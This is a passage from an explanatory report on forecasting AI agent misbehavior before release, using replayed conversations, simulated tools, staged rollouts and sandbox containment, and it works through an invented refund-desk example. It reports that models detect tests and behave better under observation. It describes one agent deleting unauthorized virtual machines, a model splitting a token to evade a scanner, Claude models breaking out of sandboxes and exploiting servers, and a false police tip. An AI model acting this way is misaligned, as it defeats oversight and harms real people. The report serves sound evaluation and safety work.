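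The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before they looked at the outcomes. They could not have fitted the new forecasts to the results, but only the first set tests prediction before release, and it did not significantly beat either the old rates (p = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (p = 0.13). The new forecasts did beat the difficult prompts, but the lead shrank (p = 0.047) when the researchers corrected an error that had made the difficult prompts look worse, and they no longer count it as a confirmed result.

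### Where the errors came from

A replay can mispredict behavior because its conversations are out of date or because its simulated conditions differ from production. The researchers separated these two sources of error by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations. The label "5.4 → 5.2" means GPT-5.4 replying in conversations from GPT-5.2's time. There are three rates to compare for each behavior.

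| Comparison | What differs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 → 5.4 against GPT-5.4 in production | Simulated or real conditions | Error from the environment |
| 5.4 → 5.2 against 5.4 → 5.4 | Older or newer conversations | Error from the choice of conversations |
| 5.4 → 5.2 against GPT-5.4 in production | Both | Error of the forecast |

The first comparison is the most direct measurement so far of why a test mispredicts production. Both sides have the same model, period of use and grader, so any difference beyond chance comes from the test environment.

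The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The two kinds of error multiply, so for calculator hacking the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main reason was that they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users, a difference they have since removed.

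Tool use is harder to simulate. A reply that uses a web search depends on what the search returns that day, and inaccurate simulated results can change what the model does next. Calculator hacking involves the browser, so it may be especially sensitive to these differences, although the simulation predicted lying about tools very well.

Old conversations did little harm, which is encouraging for anyone planning a trial, because a team can improve its test environment but can't obtain next month's conversations. But only a few months separated GPT-5.2's traffic from GPT-5.4's, and people used both models in much the same way. The typical behavior's rate also varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than from one release to the next, partly because OpenAI changed the model's instructions during that time. The researchers concluded that they should probably have sampled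 only the most recent traffic.

Later results suggest that the environment has improved but still causes errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a check in which GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. Chance could explain most of the errors for forbidden content, but not several of those for misaligned behavior.

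OpenAI now replays the same conversations in simulation with the old model and the new one, and forecasts the change in behavior between them. If the simulation halves the rate of some behavior in both models, the ratio between their rates is still right. This assumes that the simulation distorts both models equally, which is least certain when the new model uses tools differently. The company also changed the simulation so much after forecasting GPT-5.5's behavior that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the outcome, so that release lacked the sixth step, which tests the method.

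### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

Replaying real conversations also helps with a problem unrelated to scale. Models can often recognize a test, and those that do may behave better than they would with real users. The researchers measured test recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each finished conversation was a test. They also had monitors search the model's reasoning for remarks about alignment tests, and for any thoughts about how somebody might grade or oversee its work.

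| | Real traffic | Simulated deployment | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The reasoning considers grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Its false alarms on real traffic came largely from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

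A test that is easy to recognize doesn't always distort behavior. On SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks, the detector recognized the test every time, but the model's reasoning contained no mention of an alignment test. Distortion is more of a concern in tests of honesty or rule-following, where the monitors often found thoughts about an alignment test and rated their influence on the model's decisions higher than in the simulated deployment.

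The refund sandbox also has many signs that it is a test, including 50 tidy customer records and a payment tool that moves no money. An agent that notices them might ask for approval more carefully than it would in production. The trial could then mispredict production even if the shop matched the number of records, the session length and the number of runs. Replaying real complaints would remove many of these signs, but the experiment doesn't show that it would remove all of them, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had written itself. A newer model might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

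### Replaying the work of agents

Chat behavior is easier to forecast than agent behavior because most chat replies change nothing outside the conversation. An agent edits files, sends requests and depends on the responses. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage that the forecast is meant to estimate, and it is often impossible to recreate those systems exactly as they were.

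The researchers tried to get around this by having another language model play the part of the tools. They used about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' work with Codex. GPT-5.5 took over from GPT-5.4 at the last message from the user, and whenever it called a tool that needed the outside world, the simulator wrote a plausible result. The simulator had four kinds of help:

- the original trajectory, so that it could give the same answer to the same call and reproduce temporary failures
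- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 two endings of the same trajectory and asked which was real. When the simulator had no extra help, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell the endings apart.

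This is a large improvement, but the figure depends on the judge. The tests of GPT-5.6 used that newer model as the judge, and the simulated ending won only 42% of the time. An ending can also look real but be wrong. If a simulated database returns a believable customer with the wrong balance, the judge may be unable to detect the error, but the agent will refund the wrong amount.

A more useful check is whether agents misbehave as often in simulation as in real use. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own work, it misbehaved about as often as in the real trajectories, roughly within the margin of error. This is evidence that the simulated environment is realistic, but it doesn't yet test a forecast, which would require predicting a new model's behavior before release and later comparing the prediction with production.

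The closest thing to such a test came with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI predicted that the model would take more actions than GPT-5.5 at the second-highest severity level, which covers actions a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Monitoring of employees' real use then showed an increase of similar size. In one case, a user had authorized the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it deleted work on three others without asking.

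The prediction was correct and concerned an agent doing real work, so this is the best evidence that the method extends beyond chat. But some of the replayed sessions came from employees who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier. OpenAI also gives only the general size of the increase, and describes such results as a signal about its own internal use rather than a measure of safety elsewhere.

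In an earlier simulation, OpenAI found actions that severe in 0.01% of cases for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, a rate that would mean two a day at the refund desk.

OpenAI has kept using the method. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks produced about half as many high-severity warnings for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a general caveat that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

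### Longer sessions and new powers

A replay reproduces much of what a small trial leaves out. If the shop replays a dispute from its 90th step, the agent starts with a full context window, real clutter in the records and a real complaint. With enough old sessions, replays also cover fairly rare cases.

But the new agent always starts from a point the old one reached. It inherits the old agent's notes and mistakes and has little time to make its own and build on them, so the forecast largely misses errors that accumulate over a whole session. The finding that extra turns didn't help comes from chat, where the next turn usually depends less on what the model has changed in the world than it does in agent work.

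Errors in the simulation can also accumulate. If each simulated tool result has a 1% chance of sending the agent off course, a reply with 200 tool calls will stay on course only 13% of the time. The original trajectory also helps the simulator less once the new agent departs from it, which a more capable or persistent agent will probably do more often.

Records from earlier models might be of limited use in forecasting the behavior of OpenAI's long-running model of July 2026. The earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, so their records would contain few examples of what happens after an hour of trying to get past it. A replay could start the new model at the restriction, but the simulator would then have to generate an hour of realistic responses to attempts that no earlier model had made.

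Giving an agent new powers causes a more basic problem. If the shop lets its next agent negotiate with suppliers, it has no past negotiations by an agent to replay. Customers may also change what they ask for once they hear that the agent can do more. The researchers say their results are not evidence that the method can handle a sudden change in a model's abilities.

Very rare behavior also can't be forecast, because a sample may contain no cases of it, which is the reasoning behind the rule of three. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages and still uses adversarial tests for rarer dangers.

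### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, so the researchers repeated the experiment with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had agreed to share their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models rewrote the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

The forecasts were worse but still informative. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the method correctly predicted which would misbehave less, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. That is some help to a regulator with no other evidence, but a weak basis for choosing between two similar models. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which can show that the model had identified an answer as false before giving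 it. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Forecasts are again less accurate for agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, picked out the six behaviors most relevant to agents, such as claiming to have finished work that isn't done. They report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all misaligned behavior, so they presumably calculated it differently. But a separate statistical test also found the forecasts for these six significantly worse, probably because WildChat contains so little that resembles an agent's work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two messages from the user, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

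Public data allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking misbehavior in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. Ordinary chats may therefore reveal something about how models behave when more is at stake. Both methods may instead mainly pick up common faults such as overconfidence. Sheahan and Carroll don't claim to know which explanation is right.

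### Real tasks under observation

People who doubt that a simulation can be realistic enough can instead test an agent in the real world. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, named this approach in April 2026. An open-world evaluation typically gives an agent one or a few tasks in a real setting, each of which would take a person days or weeks. People can step in when the agent gets stuck, and the evaluators judge the result mainly by reading the logs.

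One of the ten examples they review resembles the refund desk. Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude agent run a small shop in an office. The first version lost money through poor planning and excessive discounts. A later version made a profit each week until journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked it into giving everything away. A replay of the shop's earlier sales would not have included customers trying that hard to get free goods.

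In an experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw harness, to build a simple breathing-exercise app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted the app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent made two notable errors. It lost track of where its login details were, so a person had to help, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one.

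Unlike a deployment simulation, the experiment shows what an agent can do under favorable conditions, not how often it would succeed. This is useful as an early warning, and the researchers told Apple a month before publishing that it might soon face a flood of automatically made apps. But by the usual 95% standard, a single success is consistent with a success rate as low as 5%. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are hard to repeat and a poor way to compare agents, since two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do.

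They also disagree with OpenAI's researchers about hiding the test from the agent. They consider hiding it "increasingly a lost cause" and told their agent that it was being tested. Telling the agent does no harm in a test of ability, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can. But it could ruin a forecast of misbehavior, since an agent may follow the rules only when it knows that someone is checking.

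Before the real attempt, the researchers held two dry runs that stopped short of submitting an app for review. The researchers found faults in the setup this way, much as they would have in a sandbox trial. But the dry runs left out the submission, for which the agent later invented a phone number, and the long wait for approval. Building and submitting the app cost about $25 in computing, while the whole experiment cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

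## What a representative test before deployment would include

Replaying old complaints shows how a new agent continues sessions that another agent began. The shop also needs to see the new agent handle refunds from start to finish, making its own mistakes in an environment as large and messy as the real one. The findings on steps, context and environment size suggest most of what such a test should include, but only a few of its parts are supported by evidence that they make forecasts more accurate.

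### Measuring the real work

The shop first has to find out what its production work looks like, including the extremes. The figures below are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Quantity | First trial | Typical production session | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Text in the context by the end | 20,000 tokens | 60,000 | 200,000 |
| Other customers with the same name | 0 | 5 | 8 or more |
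| Earlier notes and emails about the order | 0 | 3 | 40 |
| Tool calls that fail or time out | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Other sessions running at the same time | 0 | 140 | 400 |

Every session uses the same customer file and list of tools, so one number is enough for each (500,000 customers and perhaps 40 tools).

These quantities tend to rise together. A dispute that takes 100 steps probably also involves years of notes and a tool that has failed before. If the shop builds its tasks from the typical value in each row, it will never test that combination, so it should draw whole complaints at random from its records. It can include a larger share of long complaints, as long as it corrects for that when it calculates the average. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that 35% of sessions take about 10 steps, 55% about 30 and 10% about 100.

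Based on its experience with a long-running model, OpenAI also recommends tests that match real trajectories in length and variety. The best evidence that matching real use improves prediction comes from OpenAI's replayed conversations, where forecasts based on recent private traffic were more accurate than those based on old public chats. But that comparison covered chat replies, not agent behavior, and the two sets of conversations differed in more than how well they represented current users.

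A shop that has never used an agent won't know how many steps one takes to handle a complaint, since the number of clicks a person makes is a poor guide. It can find out by running the agent on a hundred past complaints before designing the rest of the test.

### Testing at several sizes

For each complaint, the shop builds three customer files, with 50, 5,000 and 500,000 customers, each including the customer concerned. It runs 100 complaints of each length with all three files, for a total of 900 runs. Suppose the agent completes these shares of the runs.

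| | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 customers | 97% | 92% | 75% |
| 5,000 customers | 96% | 91% | 72% |
| 500,000 customers | 81% | 70% | 42% |

The original trial corresponds to the top left corner. The bottom row is the best guide to production. Weighting its figures by the share of each length (0.35 × 81 + 0.55 × 70 + 0.10 × 42) gives a forecast of 71%, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

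Only the number of customers changes down the first column, and only the length of the dispute changes across the top row. If the two effects were independent, the agent should complete about 63% of long disputes with the full customer file (75% × 81/97). It completes 42%, so the two factors make each other worse, which testing one factor at a time would have missed. The reason may be that a long dispute needs more searches and each search can turn up the wrong person.

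The long tasks are real disputes, so they are also harder than the short ones. That would confound an experiment to isolate the effect of length, but a forecast should include the difficulty that comes with length in real work.

The main reason to vary the environment is that a fuller one changed the results of otherwise identical tasks, both in the experiments with a second matching customer and in the pharmaceutical company that Hua and Lian reconstructed. Scores from a full-size copy seem likely to match scores in production, but neither result shows this, and the size of the improvement is unknown.

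### Checking a curve before trusting it

Testing at full size can be expensive, and the shop may want to know what will happen when it has five million customers. It could fit a curve to the results of smaller tests and extend it. Before relying on that curve, the shop should check whether a curve fitted to the two smaller sizes predicts the result at the largest size it can test.

The prediction for longer tasks was close to the test result. The agent completed 92% of 30-step tasks with 50 customers. If the chance of failure per step is constant, it should complete 0.92^(100/30), or 76%, of 100-step tasks, and in the test it completed 75%. But this agreement is partly luck. With 100 runs, the true rate at 30 steps could easily be anywhere from 87% to 97%, so the prediction for 100 steps could be anywhere from 63% to 90%.

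The check fails badly for the customer file. On short tasks, going from 50 to 5,000 customers lowered the agent's completion rate by one point. With 500,000 customers, the agent completed 81%. Assuming a one-point drop for every hundredfold increase would have predicted 95%, and assuming a one-point drop for every 5,000 customers would have predicted less than zero.

In this example, the agent takes the first search result, and a fifth of customers give only their name. With 5,000 customers, the first result is nearly always right, but with 500,000 it is wrong about 80% of the time. That gives 0.97 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.8), or 81%. Someone who understood the mechanism could have predicted this, but fitting a smooth curve to the two smaller results would not have revealed it.

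Knowing the cause also lets the shop fix it. In experiments by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, requiring the customer's street in searches eliminated changes to the wrong account. Suppose the shop adds this requirement and retests the agent with the full customer file, using new complaints so that it isn't testing the fix on the cases that led to it. The agent now completes 95% of short tasks, 90% of medium ones and 72% of long ones, for a weighted forecast of 90%, give or take 4 points.

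Jones, Tong and colleagues came closest to testing such extrapolation in their work on the riskiest queries. But they extrapolated over the number of queries, so their results provide little evidence about extrapolating over the number of records or steps.

### Using the production harness

The shop should test the agent in the harness it plans to release, with the same tool search, compaction settings, time limits and permissions. In *AlphaEval*, changing the harness moved the same model's score by 11 points. Permissions matter because if the agent can edit any order in the sandbox, the test won't show how it responds when the production system refuses an edit. Some agents stop when they are refused, while OpenAI's long-running model looked for a way around the restriction.

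Matching production conditions is the best-supported step in this procedure. When OpenAI's researchers separated the sources of error in their forecasts, the largest errors came from the test environment, though this evidence, too, is from chat.

Compaction needs a separate check. If it happens at 100,000 tokens, the refund agent reaches it at about step 50, so only long disputes can reveal its effects. The shop can tell the agent at the start that any refund over 100 needs approval, then include 40 disputes that require such a refund after step 50 among its 100 long disputes. If the agent forgets the rule in 30% of these cases, roughly how often the agent in the staged inbox experiment deleted emails after compaction, the 40 disputes are practically certain to reveal the problem. In production, with 2,000 long disputes a day and the same share of large refunds, that failure rate would mean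 240 unapproved payments a day.

The test also has to include tools that fail and customers who word the same request in different ways. Tool failures are easy to program, but researchers at Princeton University found that wording was often the bigger problem. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, reports that agents often coped with timeouts and garbled responses but could fail when someone rephrased a request. In Lia and Dipta's experiments, however, the complications that set agents back included errors that left a payment's outcome unclear. The two findings are consistent if agents handle obvious faults well and ambiguous ones badly. A refund desk most needs to test the ambiguous ones, since an agent that wrongly assumes a payment failed will pay twice.

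### Scoring more than the refund

Suppose that in 1,000 test sessions the right amount reaches the right customer 930 times. In 20 of these, the agent also changed something it should have left alone, and in 10 others it skipped the identity check. If the shop checks only the money, it will measure a 93% success rate, even though the agent handled only 900 sessions correctly. The shop can find the unwanted changes by comparing the whole database before and after each session, as ComplexMCP does, but somebody has to look at the trajectories to find the skipped identity checks.

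The Princeton researchers had a language model check each transcript against a list of rules, such as correct amounts and no unauthorized changes. For each violation, the model quoted the evidence and rated the severity. On tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the most common violation for all models was a wrong charge or refund. Severity ratings matter because an ordinary success rate counts a badly formatted reply the same as a payment to a stranger.

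Checking each action separately isn't enough either. OpenAI describes a run in which its long-running model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran, so the complete token never appeared in one place. It wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A reviewer who read the whole run would have easily spotted it.

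Tools for this kind of review are still developing. NIST, the US standards agency, is working on automated probes that run inside an agent's workflow and build an audit trail, starting with checks on whether the agent's factual claims have support.

Fuller scoring mainly changes what the shop predicts, and there is only weak evidence that it makes the prediction more accurate. In OpenAI's test with public chats, forecasts of misaligned behavior got slightly worse when the grader couldn't see the models' reasoning, perhaps by chance. Graders also make mistakes. The Princeton researchers found that faulty answer keys in tau-bench made agents look overconfident, because agents lost marks for correct answers they were sure of. The shop should have a person read a sample of both passed and failed sessions.

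### Choosing the number of runs

The 900 runs measure how often the agent succeeds, but they can't rule out a rare and expensive mistake. To test for one, the shop first has to decide how often it can tolerate it. Suppose it can accept 20 payments a day to the wrong person, or 1 in 1,000 sessions. By the rule of three, 3,000 sessions on different complaints without a wrong payment would rule out a higher rate with about 95% confidence.

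Good agents often fail a test that allows no mistakes. An agent that pays the wrong person once in 10,000 sessions makes this mistake at a tenth of the allowed rate, yet it has a 26% chance of making it at least once in 3,000 sessions. The shop can avoid rejecting such an agent by running more sessions and allowing one or two mistakes. Each row below gives the same assurance that the true rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000.

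| Wrong payments allowed | Sessions needed | Chance that an agent with a rate of 1 in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |

The shop has to choose a row before the test starts. If it plans for 3,000 sessions, sees one wrong payment and then extends the test to 4,700 in the hope of seeing no more, it gives a bad agent two chances to pass.

Repeating the same complaints doesn't count toward these totals, but it shows whether the agent fails on the same ones each time or on different ones. The Princeton researchers run every task five times for this reason. The shop could do the same with 100 complaints and have a person handle any kind that the agent always gets wrong.

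Most agents in the Princeton study could not tell the tasks they would get right from the ones they would get wrong, so the harness should use fixed rules to choose which cases to hand over to a person. For example, it could hand over any complaint with two matching customers.

These statistics are sound only for complaints that resemble the tested ones. The agent could still mishandle a kind of complaint that isn't in the shop's records, which is one reason to release it gradually.

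### Predictions and staged release

Before release, the shop writes down what it expects and which results would make it stop the rollout. It then gives the agent 1% of customers, or about 200 sessions a day, and after five days compares the results with what it expected.

| | Prediction from the test | Pause the release if, in 1,000 sessions, |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds handled correctly | 90% | fewer than 86% are |
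| Payments to the wrong person | At most 1 in 1,000 | there are 4 or more |
| Refunds over 100 without approval | None | there is 1 |

The first threshold allows for chance in both the test and the first 1,000 sessions. If the true rate of wrong payments were 1 in 1,000, four or more would occur in 1,000 sessions only about 2% of the time. If the results stay within these limits, the shop extends the agent to 10% of customers and then to all of them, repeating the comparison at each stage.

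Choosing the 1% by picking customers at random, and giving the agent everything they send, would let the test include collisions between sessions from the same customer. If sessions were picked at random instead, a customer who complained by both email and chat would almost never reach the agent twice. Picking the simplest complaints would repeat the original trial's mistake. Even with randomly chosen customers, only one or two sessions will run at a time at the 1% stage, compared with 140 at full volume, so problems from an overloaded database or payment system may not appear until late.

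A staged release does little good unless the shop can stop the agent and undo what it did. OpenAI built a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to let it continue. The company made the first version deliberately cautious and has since reduced unnecessary interruptions. At the shop's scale, a monitor that wrongly stops 1% of sessions would interrupt 200 customers a day. Pausing a session also doesn't recover money already sent, so the shop could hold every payment for a few hours while staff can still cancel it. It could also keep enough staff to handle complaints by hand if it has to withdraw the agent.

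OpenAI's experience supports this part of the procedure. Limited, monitored use of its long-running model exposed problems that earlier tests had missed, though the company gives no figures for how much the resulting new tests helped. When its researchers compared their frozen forecasts with the results, they also saw how far off their prediction for calculator hacking was, which led them to look for the cause. Without a written forecast, a company can easily persuade itself afterward that it expected the result.

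### Official and academic guidance

Official guidance covers some of this procedure. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft is voluntary, covers both language models and agents, and is meant for companies that build or deploy AI. Its three parts cover choosing what to measure, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every goal of an evaluation and plans guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

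According to the Princeton researchers, the draft already discusses how many times to run each task, how to find faults in a test, how to report statistical uncertainty and why evaluators should release transcripts. They want it to also treat reliability as a separate goal with four parts: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, how well it handles changed conditions, whether it can predict its own failures, and how bad those failures are. They also want reports to distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that work alone, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but far too low for an agent working alone.

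Like the refund procedure, these recommendations include repeated runs, altered conditions and reading whole trajectories. They don't include testing with larger databases or longer tasks, which would be the most valuable addition for a company like the shop. An agent could score well on all four parts of the Princeton scheme when tested with 50 customers and still pick the first of six matching names in production.

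A related NIST publication, AI 800-3, shows how to statistically separate a model's score on a particular set of questions from its performance on questions of that kind in general. The shop faces the same problem when it generalizes from 100 complaints to all complaints, although NIST's examples don't involve agents. They use data from 22 models on three question-answering benchmarks.

Other guidance leaves more decisions to the tester. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes evaluations of agents from its scope because they raise further questions about reliability, scaffolding and sandbox setup. It notes that many of its practices apply to agents anyway, and refers readers to NIST's draft, an example protocol by METR and the Princeton research. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced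 a draft of a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organization's own goals. That suits the shop better than a fixed benchmark, since no benchmark includes its customers or its refund policy, but the shop would still have to decide how large its test database should be.

### What it costs

Long sessions account for most of the computing cost. The harness sends the whole context to the model at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads a total of 110,000 tokens over a 10-step refund and 10.1 million over a 100-step dispute. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, with a 90% discount on repeated text, the 10-step refund costs about 9 cents, a 30-step refund 44 cents and the 100-step dispute $3.57. These figures leave out the higher price of output tokens and the savings from compaction.

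| Part of the test | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 30 | $3 |
| Three lengths and three customer files | 900 | $1,230 |
| Second test after fixing the search | 300 | $410 |
| Rare wrong payments, two allowed | 6,300 | $3,970 |
| 100 complaints, five times each | 500 | $315 |

The full procedure costs about $6,000, which is 2,000 times as much as the original trial but very little for a company that handles 20,000 refunds a day. If a wrong payment costs the company $50 on average, 20 wrong payments a day would cost it $6,000 in six days.

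People's time is a bigger concern. If working out the right result takes ten minutes per complaint, 6,300 complaints take 1,050 hours. The shop can avoid most of this work by using complaints that its staff have already settled. For the large set, the shop only needs to know who should have received the money, and a program can check that. Past decisions contain errors, so a person should review the cases where the agent and the staff disagree.

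When the shop later changes a prompt or a tool, it doesn't need to repeat the whole test. She and Lin's method of choosing informative questions is well suited to these smaller retests.

### Private data

Real complaints contain names, addresses and sometimes bank details, and the shop may not have the right to copy them into a test system or send them to a new model provider. Invented data avoids the problem but tends to be too tidy, as the first trial showed.

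Replacing the names in real records is a reasonable compromise, but the usual method can give every customer a different false name. The six people who shared a name then no longer do, and the test becomes as easy as it was with 50 customers. The shop should instead replace every occurrence of a name with the same false name, and treat streets and email addresses the same way. It should also keep the spelling mistakes, duplicate accounts and contradictory notes, which a careful data team may be inclined to clean up.

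Consistent replacement protects privacy less well, because someone who knows that a customer bought a kayak and returned it twice may still recognize the record. The shop should therefore keep the copy inside the systems that already hold its customer data, limit who can read the transcripts, and delete them after the test.

### Realism against containment

The more closely a test resembles production, the more damage an agent can do during it. In one evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had enabled internet access, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went outside the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer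 enables internet access by default.

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases behind the decision. Claude had used a flaw in a server's software to run commands on it, reached data that required a fee or an access token, used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own page-fetching tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website.

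In that last case, the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. It came to a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, buying things and entering personal data but "did not rule out form submissions". This is an ordinary gap in requirements, and it would have harmed nobody in a sealed copy of the web.

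Anthropic says it will keep the internet off until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these", and it has moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them. This makes its tests less realistic. A saved copy of a website doesn't change, run out of stock or respond to an unexpected request, and a model may notice that it is using a copy and behave better as a result.

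Even so, the decision seems right. The model sent the false tip on July 18, and Anthropic didn't discover it until September 28, so for ten weeks it couldn't respond to the incident or use it to prevent another. Anthropic considered the impact of these cases minimal, but it could only know that afterward.

Read-only access can help keep a test realistic, but it is safe only if the services the agent can reach are secure. OpenAI used it for some network services when it simulated coding sessions. Bot Mutiny describes another case, in which Claude Mythos Preview found a script on a university's server that would return any file on request. The model used the script to read the script's own code, found a flaw in it and exploited the flaw to run commands on the server. A tester who allows read access should limit it to a list of known services.

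Testers also have to check that a supposedly closed environment has no connection to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in the earlier incidents, when Claude broke into the systems of real organizations, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since reviewed its internal sandboxes and found configuration errors that models had used, though none led to a break-in outside. The company also added a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

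The conflict is milder for the refund agent, which doesn't need the open internet. Its test can send payments to an imitation of the payment system that reproduces the real one's delays and errors, and deliver emails to a mailbox that only the testers can read. The mailbox is easy to forget, and without it a test with real customer records could email thousands of people about refunds they never requested. Before the first run, someone should try to reach the live payment system and an outside address from inside the sandbox, and confirm that both attempts fail.

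The last part of the test is a staged release in production, with payments on hold and a limit on their size, because the sandbox still can't show how real customers and banks will respond. Customers at that stage bear some risk they didn't volunteer for, which is a good reason to do everything else in the sandbox first.

### What a small team can leave out

A team of two should first drop the smaller customer files and the curve. They help explain failures and predict results beyond the tested range, but a team that can copy its whole database can test at full size instead. Next, the team can drop the attempt to separate the causes, and then the repeated runs.

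The thousands of runs needed to catch rare mistakes are harder to give up, but human approval can replace them for a while. Suppose a smaller shop gets 50 complaints a day. It could test the agent on 100 past complaints, including 40 of the longest, using its full customer file and production harness, and compare the database before and after each run. At the same prices, that would cost about $160. If the agent pays no wrong person in the 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or three wrong payments every two days. The shop would therefore have a person approve every payment at first, which would take about 100 minutes a day at two minutes each. After 60 days, it would have 3,000 reviewed sessions with real customers. If the reviewers have found no wrong payments, the shop can conclude that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000 and start allowing small refunds without approval.
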